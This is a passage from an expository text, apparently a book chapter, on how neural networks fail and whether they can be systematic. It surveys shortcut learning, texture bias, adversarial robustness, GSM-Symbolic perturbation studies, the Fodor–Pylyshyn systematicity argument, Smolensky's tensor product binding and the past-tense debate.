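Networks also fail when nobody is trying to fool them, for example by relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another, and a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. A pneumonia detector could therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital, and accuracy often fell on X-rays from elsewhere. Testing on held-back images from the same hospitals cannot reveal this, because the shortcut works on those too.

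Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found a more general shortcut in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks relied more on texture than on shape. The researchers had people and networks classify images in which the two conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 42.9% for AlexNet.

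Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on images with several kinds of noise absent from its training. So this kind of network can learn to prefer shape, but texture predicts the labels in ordinary ImageNet well enough that training does not push the network to rely on shape.

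The bias has since shrunk in some larger networks. In 2023 Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, an image transformer with 22 billion weights, chose the shape 87% of the time, which is still less often than humans do.

### What robustness costs in vision

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the experiment with the digits, it cut the network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that even after adversarial training, the network assigned an average probability of 81.4% to the wrong answers it still gave.

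Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the accuracy lost by using this defence. RobustBench is a public ranking that records how often image classifiers are still right under a standard set of attacks. Bunzel compared its 186 models, published up to 2024, with ordinary networks. The last column below covers only the models for which the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design was available.

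| Photographs | Largest change per pixel | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Models have become much more robust to attack. On CIFAR-10, a well-known defence from 2018 was 87% accurate on unaltered photographs and 45% accurate under attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% and 75.3%. It is still about six points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%, and an attacker can still change its answer on many photographs that it gets right.

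Larger networks are harder to fool, but the gains come slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in model size cut the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data cut it by only 3.2%. They also found that adversarial training helped with changes to the structure of an image but not with changes of colour. A good score against one kind of change therefore says little about others. (Some researchers have tried borrowing defences from the brain's visual system instead.)

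### Changing an arithmetic problem

Similar questions arise for language models when words and numbers are changed. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Since the steps of the solution stay the same, a system that had learned the method should do about equally well on every version.

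Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers reduced accuracy more than changing the names. The drops varied widely between models. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%, while Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%.

A second test added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

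| Model | Problems from templates | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were reproducing steps they had seen in training rather than reasoning formally. Many symbolists already suspected something similar, and the study became a standard citation for that view.

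The fall in accuracy on new names and numbers is the weaker of the two results, as Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). A model that gets 80% of such problems right will typically vary by about 4 points from one set of 100 to the next (√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4), so chance alone could produce a gap of 12 points between its best and worst of 50 sets. The new numbers were also larger. In one template, the original total was 62 toys and the new totals ran from 100 to 500. They estimated that on this template, even if Phi-3.5-mini always chose the right steps, it would get all the sums right 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% with more suitable ones. This estimate covers only one template, so it cannot explain the whole result. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the differences would not be statistically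 significant under the critics' assumptions, but that such testing added little to their main argument.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then retested 20 of the open models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, and the effect disappeared in four of those after allowing for the size of the numbers. For two of the other four, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. All 20 models are small by current standards. These results give little support to a general claim about reasoning, although a few models probably did depend on familiar wording.

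Chance and larger numbers cannot explain a loss of 30 points from one irrelevant clause, but it is unclear whether the clauses were really irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, repeated the test with new clauses written by a language model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy on the full set as models had in 2024. A second language model then judged which clauses a sensible reader might take into account, such as a mention that an item had a different price last month. On the 117 of 945 clauses that it judged truly irrelevant, the three models lost 0 to 2 points.

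That is good evidence that the newer models ignore plainly irrelevant information. It is less clear that ambiguity explains all the earlier failures. A second judge agreed only weakly about which clauses to keep, and selecting the most obviously irrelevant clauses may also select those least likely to mislead a model. Some of the 2024 errors are also hard to attribute to ambiguity, since small kiwis still count towards the total.

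Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, to see where it goes wrong. By layer 22, the internal state no longer shows whether a problem is about, say, ducks or muffins. By layer 36 the model has settled which operations to perform, from layer 40 it fills in the numbers, and at the end it produces the answer. To find out when the operations were settled, they copied internal states from one problem into the processing of another and checked whether the answer changed.

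The irrelevant clause caused errors when Llama-3.3-70B was choosing operations. Qu and Gomes traced these errors to a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between words. When they strengthened the heads that worked against the wrong plan, the model recovered about half of the answers it had lost, so the right plan must often have been available to it. The model follows an orderly procedure with one easily disturbed step, which means it does more than match surface patterns but does not reason reliably.

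More capable models are much less affected by such changes. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, paraphrased the 100 original problems, added misspellings, changed the layout or inserted irrelevant sentences. The paper's score gives more weight to larger changes. When irrelevant sentences were inserted, o4-mini's score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not fall, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.89 to 0.68. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by at most one point when they were given a partly worked solution with steps missing or added.

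Reducing the effect of irrelevant information can require much more text, at least for smaller models. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests on Bengali versions of arithmetic problems with distracting information. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points. Models that write out long reasoning first lost 14 to 20 points but used about five times as much text.

### No answer and a confident wrong answer

When a user entered the name of an organism MYCIN did not know, the program rejected it and asked again. A rule system can stop like this because its rules apply only when their conditions match. An ordinary image classifier cannot, because its last step turns the scores for a fixed list of labels into percentages that add up to 100. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog" and their scores are 5 and 0, the network gives "cat" about 99%, even if the photograph shows a teapot. The percentage reflects how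 far one label is ahead of the others, not whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient was also a confident wrong answer, and language models can produce a refusal as they can any other text. When Golsefid removed essential information from the arithmetic problems, the four models flagged the omission 92% to 95% of the time. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of them flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise went ahead with the calculation. The stronger reasoning model, o4-mini, did no better on these problems than GPT-4o-mini. The models were prompted for a number, which may have encouraged them to calculate anyway, but they still flagged missing information under the same prompt.

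Rule systems and trained networks also fail in different places. MYCIN failed on a case its authors had left out, and a doctor reading the rules could have noticed that none of them covered death. An adversarial example differs only slightly from an input the network gets right, and finding one takes a search. The author of a rule system can fix a failure by adding the missing rule, though there may always be more rules to add. A network has to be retrained on the cases it gets wrong, which in vision has usually made it less accurate on ordinary images.

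### Whether people are as sensitive

Small changes designed to fool networks can also influence people, although people do not mistake a slightly altered photograph for an ostrich. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and found that the changes pushed them towards the wrong answer. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers gave people unlimited time and asked which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered to look like a cat to a network more often than chance would predict. The effect was small, but it shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to these changes, which supports the view that some of them contain real features.

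The comparison between networks and people is uneven. An attacker can calculate the worst change for a network from its weights, but nobody can do this for a brain, so experimenters can only show people changes designed for networks. Some attacks also alter the image so much that the original label no longer fits. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people would get only about 90% right on CIFAR-10 photographs attacked at the standard strength, so a perfect score on that test is not a sensible goal.

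People's mistakes are more like the networks' when problems involve words and numbers. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told young schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 children, 76 combined the numbers and gave an age. Adults asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Griffiths and colleagues add that people, like language models, judge an argument's logic partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. Children who work out the captain's age have usually learned that school problems have numerical answers and use all the numbers given. Models trained on many such problems may well have picked up the same habit. That would explain their errors with the kiwis and the impossible premises without showing that the children or the models cannot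 reason.

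## The systematicity argument against neural networks

A network that subtracts the small kiwis has made a mistake, and better training may remove it. The objection in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) would apply even to a network that made no mistakes. It starts from an ability that people hardly notice. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism gives no reason why these abilities should go together. Their argument has three premises:

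1. Thought is systematic: the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others related to it.
2. If mental representations contain their parts, as a sentence contains its words, this explains why thought is systematic.
3. Connectionist networks do not explain it, unless they implement a system whose representations contain their parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism is at best a theory of implementation. It might explain how the brain carries out symbolic processing, much as electronics explains how a computer runs a program, but it would not be a rival account of thinking.

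### Sentences and their parts

A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because the book teaches each phrase separately. Native speakers do not have such gaps, although they do learn words separately and can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thought is systematic too. They called a mind with arbitrary gaps "punctate" and held that no such minds exist.

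A more familiar argument starts from productivity, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Anyone can extend "This is the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt", and a finite brain seems able to handle an unlimited number of sentences only by building them from parts. But nobody understands infinitely many sentences, so a connectionist can deny that the ability is unlimited. Rumelhart and McClelland did so, pointing out that people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory, since people easily follow the equally nested story of the house that Jack built. They still based their case on systematicity, which requires no assumption about infinity.

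Fodor and Pylyshyn called their preferred design "Classical". Its representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Its processes also respond to that arrangement. One such machine might follow the rule of writing P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, so it would get A from A&B and C from C&D. A simple network could get A from A&B with a unit labelled "A&B" that excites a unit labelled "A". The first unit does not contain "A" as a part, even though its label does, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped the labels. The designer has to connect the unit for C&D to the unit for C separately, and nothing about networks requires that connection. A network could therefore draw the conclusion from two statements joined by "and", fail with three, and succeed with four.

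Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that distributed representation does not answer their objection. A pattern over a hundred units has parts, but these count as constituents only if they are representations with their own meanings. Features that combine a person with a role do not answer it either. A network might represent "John loves Mary" with one feature for John-as-lover and another for Mary-as-loved. If these features are basic, John-as-lover is no more related to John-as-loved than to any other feature. The network could have John-as-lover without John-as-loved, and then it could not represent Mary loving John.

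### A language with four sentences

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "loves", these cover every combination of who loves whom. If every mind in a population understood exactly these four sentences, each mind's behaviour would be perfectly systematic even if it only stored them as a list of unanalysed items.

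The list would not explain why all the minds have the same four sentences, because a list could contain any of the 2^4 = 16 possible sets of them. A mind that builds its sentences from names and a relation R can have only four of these sets. With both names it has all four sentences, with only a it has aRa, with only b it has bRb, and with neither it has none. Any such mind that has aRb must therefore also have bRa. With ten names there are 100 sentences, and a list could contain any of about 10^30 sets of them, while a mind that builds its sentences could have only 1,024.

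Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a brain might store such a small language as a list, since this is probably the most efficient method. But they ask for some level of description that explains why the list is complete. Testing a single mind's performance cannot answer this, because the question is why a certain kind of mind exists.

A connectionist could declare that every network with a unit for aRb also has one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and replied that the connectionist would still need a mechanism to ensure this, and that the only known mechanism was the Classical one. In *Systematicity redux*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin presents the result as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought (an internal system of sentence-like representations), it is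 not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

### How systematic people are

Critics have attacked the claim that thought is systematic, and some call it a myth. Idioms are an obvious exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help anyone see that "the man kicked the bucket" reports a death. Other cases are less clear. Everyone can think that John drank the tea, but it is debatable whether "the tea drank John" expresses a thought or is only a grammatical string of words.

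People's reasoning is even less systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that people would generally be equally good at inferences of the same logical type. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that tests something close to this. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people leave out the 7. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be above a certain age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the under-age customer, although the logic is the same.

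The usual defence separates competence, what people know, from performance, what they manage on a given occasion. People may know the logic of "if" and still fail to apply it to an unfamiliar puzzle. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim much harder to refute, because a defender can blame almost any failure on performance. Wason's puzzle is not evidence against the claim that people are systematic in what they can understand, because everyone who fails it still understands the rule about vowels. People seem more systematic in the thoughts they can have than in the conclusions they draw.

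The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa (2020) makes the claim more precise in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*. On this reading, a person would not be able to think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John. The dependence holds between thoughts with the same parts, so someone who has never heard of Mary can still think that John loves John. Aizawa points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn were unsure how systematic language is, and that Fodor thought even a little systematicity would be enough for the argument. On this view, the task is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is.

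This reply saves the premise but weakens it. If systematicity is a strong tendency with exceptions rather than a law, explaining it no longer requires an architecture that guarantees it. A theory that predicts such a tendency is also a candidate, and the Classical theory has to explain the exceptions by adding assumptions about memory, attention or familiarity.

### Whether having parts is enough

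Aizawa has argued that Classical architectures do not guarantee systematicity either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) recount the argument in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*. A machine could have symbols for John, Mary and Jane and for several relations, and a program that lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. The meanings of its sentences would depend on their parts in the ordinary way. But it could not represent Mary loving John, even though it could represent John loving Mary. So representations with parts make systematicity possible without ensuring it, which is the same complaint that was made against networks.

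Assuming that the program allows every combination would not explain why it does. Aizawa compares this assumption to one in ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add the assumption that the circles carrying these two planets stay in line with the Sun, although the rest of his theory would work equally well if they did not. In Copernicus's system the two planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they cannot appear far from it. Ptolemy's assumption gives the right answer but does not explain it as Copernicus's system does. Requiring recursion, in which rules apply to their own results, does not help either. Recursion ensures that a machine that can write a sentence can also write its negation, and the negation of that, but it does not ensure that the machine can swap John and Mary.

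Robert Hadley noticed the same symmetry between the two theories but concluded that both explain systematicity, since either one implies that thought is systematic once suitable assumptions are added. Aizawa (2003) replies that a theory does not explain a fact by implying it if the implication depends on arbitrary assumptions, and that both theories rely on such assumptions.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbolic systems are systematic by default. For example, the relation "introduced" needs three names. If the available names are Ann, Bill and Claire, the simplest rule allows any name in any position, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sentences, including odd ones such as "Ann introduced Ann to Ann". To create gaps, a designer has to divide the names into classes, for example by allowing only Ann in the first position and only Bill or Claire in the others. This leaves 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 sentences,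 and Bill can no longer introduce anyone. The designer needs a reason to choose this longer rule, whereas a network can have gaps without any extra rule.

The reply is fair, but it changes the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn first asked what an architecture makes necessary, whereas calling systematicity the default means that the systematic version of a theory is simpler. Simplicity is a matter of degree, and evolution and learning need not produce the simplest system. The revised argument therefore shows only that connectionists have more to explain, not that they cannot explain systematicity.

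In 2014 Steven Phillips and William Wilson proposed something firmer than a default, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the maps between them. One of its basic notions is the product. Roughly, the product of the set of names with itself is a collection of pairs in which every choice of a first name and a second name picks out exactly one member. A collection without the pair (Mary, John) is not a product, because choosing Mary first and John second picks out nothing. If the mind's representations of who loves whom form a product, no pair can be missing. Phillips and Wilson thus identify a class of theories that must be systematic. But a sceptic can ask why minds should use products instead of less tidy collections, which is a more precise form of Aizawa's question about added assumptions.

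### Binding names to roles with numbers

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about networks drew the most constructive response. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument wrongly assumes connectionists do without structured representations. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, had outlined a way to put constituents into networks in a 1987 conference paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, although Fodor and Pylyshyn had written that there were no serious proposals for doing so. Smolensky worked out his proposal in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

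The method uses one pattern of activity for each person (the "filler") and another for each role. To bind a person to a role, a network multiplies every number in the person's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. The result is called a tensor product. To represent a whole sentence, the network adds up its bindings. As a small example, let

Mary = (1, 2), John = (3, 1), lover = (1, 1), loved = (1, −1).

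Each pattern has two numbers, so a binding takes 2 × 2 = 4 units. This example omits the verb, which would need its own role.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the unit multiplies (person × role) | first × first | first × second | second × first | second × second |
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| John as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: "Mary loves John" | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

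To find the lover, the network takes the dot product of each pair of units in the sum with the pattern for "lover", multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Units 1 and 2 give 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and units 3 and 4 give 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The dot product of "lover" with itself is 2, so dividing by 2 gives (1, 2), which is Mary. For the loved one, the same steps give 4 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 6 and 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, and dividing by 2 gives (3, 1), which is John.

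The tensor product represents "John loves Mary" as (4, 2, 3, −1), which differs from its pattern for "Mary loves John". Simply adding the patterns for the two people would give (4, 3) for both sentences and lose the information about who loves whom. Keeping track of who fills which role is the problem of variable binding, and the tensor product solves it with ordinary multiplication and addition. Every unit takes part in representing both people.

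Recovery is exact here because the two role patterns are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. If the pattern for "loved" were (1, 0) instead, "Mary loves John" would be (4, 1, 3, 2). Taking the dot product with "lover" and dividing by 2 would then give (2.5, 2.5), which is Mary's pattern plus half of John's. Smolensky proved that the amount of contamination depends on how similar the roles are. He also proved that recovery can still be exact if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The network then has to use a specially computed pattern in place of the role itself. In this example (0, 1) works, since its dot product with "lover" is 1 and with "loved" is 0, and it recovers Mary's pattern, (1, 2), exactly.

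Two units cannot represent three linearly independent roles, so a network with more roles than role units will start to confuse them. Its accuracy declines gradually, as connectionists would want. Nested sentences need many more units. To represent "Bill thinks that Mary loves John", the network can treat the whole pattern for the inner sentence as a filler and bind it to another role. With 100 units for people and 10 for roles, a simple sentence takes 1,000 units, one level of nesting takes 10,000, and two levels take 100,000.

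### Whether tensor products are only implementation

Smolensky proposed a subsymbolic view, in which symbols and rules are useful approximate descriptions of a system that actually works on numbers. The network would represent the structure of a sentence, but process it through many weak constraints acting on the numbers in parallel, instead of applying rules one after another. He did not want to build an exact copy of symbolic AI out of network parts. He thought such a copy might be faster and more tolerant of hardware faults, but would be "just as brittle" as the original.

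Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a Classical sentence contains its constituents. Whenever "Mary loves John" occurs, so does "Mary", which can therefore cause things to happen. In the tensor product, the pattern (1, 2) does not appear among the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1, and exists only after something has extracted it. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still maintained that the solution fails, although its vectors encode Classical trees. On this view, parts that can be recovered but are not actually present cannot explain what the system does.

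The example above suggests that this is too strict. Suppose the relation is "is married to", so "John is married to Mary" follows from "Mary is married to John". A Classical machine draws this inference by finding the two names and writing them in the opposite order. With the patterns above, a network can draw it by reversing the signs of units 2 and 4, which turns (4, −2, 3, 1) into (4, 2, 3, −1). The network never extracts Mary or John, and the same step works for any two people, including people whose patterns it has never used. The operation is sensitive to the structure of the sentence, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required, even though the parts are not present as separate items.

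A network does not need literal constituents to be systematic. If it has patterns for Mary, John and the two roles, and can bind them, it can represent Mary and John in either role. Whether it implements a Classical system depends on how exactly the network and the system have to match. If the role patterns are orthogonal, the match is exact and the network can fairly be called an implementation. If they overlap, the network makes characteristic errors about who did what to whom, which the symbolic description does not predict. If people make the same errors, the numerical account captures something about human psychology that the symbolic one leaves out, so it is more than an implementation.

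Smolensky suggested that the representation of coffee varies with its context, so that coffee in a can and coffee on a tree have somewhat different patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that inference requires stable meanings. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, and similar meanings would not guarantee it. This is a good objection to the subsymbolic view, but it does not affect the tensor products, in which Mary's pattern is the same whether she is the lover or the loved one.

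The argument is stronger against networks in general. A network of units and weights doesn't have to bind people to roles in this way, and Smolensky had to design the scheme. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Smolensky accepted that what a symbolic system does almost automatically takes considerable ingenuity in a connectionist one. Even so, neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist*, published in the 1990s, notes that no leading classicist had conceded in print that connectionists had provided a non-classical explanation of systematicity.

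### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Much of the disagreement since then comes from two uses of the word "systematicity". *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza et al., 2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour, which is getting the related cases right, from systematic representations, which have internal structure that makes the cases related. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, but most tests of neural networks measure behaviour. For example, when Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni announced in 2023 that a network had met the challenge, Goodale and Mascarenhas disputed both whether it behaved systematically and whether the result was relevant to the original question.

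A subject can pass a behavioural test without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. In one test of animals' reasoning, an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. An animal may pass without grasping sameness, since experiments by Mike Young and colleagues showed that some animals respond only to how much variety a set of items contains. A young child who does not search for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but be distracted or uninterested. Vegner and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. A network may pass a test by using a trick, or fail because it cannot use the right internal structure even though it has it. They recommend also examining networks' internals, where researchers have already found some patterns that bind things to their attributes.

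The difficulty of a test also matters. In 1994 Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity. A weakly systematic learner handles new combinations of words in positions where it has already met them. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can use a word in a position where it has never met it. For instance, it can understand "John loves Mary" after seeing "Mary" only as a subject. Vegner and colleagues think this last level is closest to what people do. Researchers can test for it only if they know what the learner has seen, and they rarely know this for a large language model. Its training text probably contains every common name in every common position, so getting "John loves Mary" right is not strong evidence that the model has reached this level.

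Engineers care about behaviour, so a list that contains all four sentences would be an entirely satisfactory product. Eponon and colleagues complain that techniques such as having a language model write out its reasoning are like Ptolemy's extra assumption, because they produce the right behaviour without making it a consequence of the design. This is a weak objection to a product, since Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets well enough to be useful for centuries. Internal structure matters to an engineer because tests can cover only a small fraction of the possible sentences. With 1,000 names there are a million sentences about who loves whom, and a test of 5,000 covers half a per cent of them. Evidence that the network binds any name to any role in the same way is a reason to trust it on the rest.

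Showing that a network behaves systematically does not explain why there are no punctate minds, which is what a theorist of mind wants to know. Connectionists can propose learning as the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. A network with too few units to store every sentence separately has to reuse what the sentences share, much as the family-tree network of 1986 had to describe 24 people with six units. If the language it learns is systematic, this reuse will tend to make the network systematic too. Learning would then explain why minds tend to be systematic, but not why they must be. This fits the evidence about people reasonably well, since their systematicity is patchy. The account also predicts that minds with unusual experience should have unusual gaps.

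Some philosophers go further and hold that human thought is systematic because language is. Aizawa is sceptical, and the claim can be tested on animals, which lack language. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that an animal able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. If they are right about animals in general, language cannot be the source of systematicity, although it could still come from learning in a world where either shape can be the larger one.

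## Applying a rule to new items and new combinations

To test whether a network behaves systematically, researchers train it on some of the cases a rule covers and test it on others. The result depends heavily on how the test cases differ from the training cases. Some test cases apply the rule to a new item. For example, someone who understands "walk twice" can learn an unfamiliar verb, "dax", and immediately carry out "dax twice". Others combine familiar words in a new way, as "jump around left" does for a learner who has never met those words together. A test command may also need more steps than any the learner has practised.

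A written rule for "twice" covers all three cases because it applies to any action and to results of any length. A network can do well on one case and fail completely on another. People who argue about whether networks follow rules often have different cases in mind.

### The past tenses of new verbs

English verbs were psychology's favourite example of rule-following. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children who learn an invented verb such as "rick" will say "ricked", which they cannot have memorised. Young children also tend to say "came" at first, then often say "comed" or "camed" as their vocabulary grows, and later return to "came". Psychologists took both facts as strong evidence that children learn a rule.

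Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), tried to get the same behaviour from a network with no stored rule. They compared this with a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a simple rule but comes from balls of wax pressing on each other, without the wax containing that rule.

Their network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Every input unit was connected directly to every output unit, with no hidden units between them, giving 211,600 weights. Each unit stood for a feature of one sound together with a feature of the sound before it and one of the sound after it. When an output unit wrongly stayed off, the learning procedure slightly raised its weights from the active input units, and when one wrongly came on, it lowered them.

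Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. The new verbs pushed the weights so strongly towards the regular ending that the network started to get the common irregular verbs wrong, as children do. With more training it recovered, and by the end made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

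To test generalisation, they used 86 less common verbs that were not in the training set, 72 of them regular. They measured how strongly the output supported each possible past tense, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted any form above 0.2 as a response.

| Response to the new regular verbs | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one other | 12 |
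| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| No form above 0.2 | 6 |

The network got 60 of the 72 verbs right (83%) on a generous count and 48 (67%) on a strict count. It never used the wrong variant of the regular ending, such as the "d" sound of "jogged" where English has the "t" sound of "walked". It also picked up patterns among the irregular verbs, producing both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling". But some of its errors were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and it gave no clear answer for "jump".

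### Pinker and Prince's objections

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince used the strict count of 24 failures in 72. They considered this a poor result after some 190 rounds of training, since no adult gets stuck on the past tense of "soak" or "glare". They traced the failures to the network's lack of a variable standing for any verb stem. A rule that adds "-ed" to a stem works whatever the stem sounds like. The network had learned only responses to particular sounds, so it could fail on a new verb that shared too few sounds with the training verbs, or shared them with verbs that formed their past tenses in conflicting ways.

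They also objected to how the network coded sounds. The Australian language Oykangand distinguishes "albal" (straight) from "albalbal" (ramrod straight). Both words contain the same set of three-sound sequences, so the network could not have told them apart. "Silt" and "slit" sound alike but have no such sequence in common.

A further objection was that the network received only sounds, so it had to give identical-sounding verbs the same past tense. People say that a hockey player "high-sticked" the goalie, although the past tense of "stick" is "stuck", because "high-stick" comes from a noun. Pinker and Prince explained "broadcasted" and "joy-rided", which some Americans began to say in the 1920s, in the same way.

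Pinker and Prince proposed that people form regular past tenses by rule and look up irregular ones in memory. People remember a form more easily if they hear it often or if it resembles others they know. This would explain why the most common English verbs are irregular and why many rarer irregular verbs survive in families such as "sing" and "ring". Pinker and Prince also rejected Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation of the children's errors. The network's errors on irregular verbs began when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to 80%, and Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated how abruptly a child's vocabulary changes.

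Some of these objections concern one early network and others concern networks in general, and readers have disagreed about how broadly they apply. According to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022), Pinker and Prince claimed that any neural network would share several of the shortcomings. But they wrote in a letter to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that they had never claimed networks could not learn the past-tense rule in principle. They wanted to know how people actually learn it.

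Modern networks have largely overcome the criticisms of their performance. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) used an encoder-decoder network, in which one network reads the verb sound by sound and another writes out the past tense, so the three-sound coding is no longer needed. They concluded that such networks overcome most of the 1988 criticisms without simplifying the task. This is good evidence that a network can apply a regular pattern to new items.

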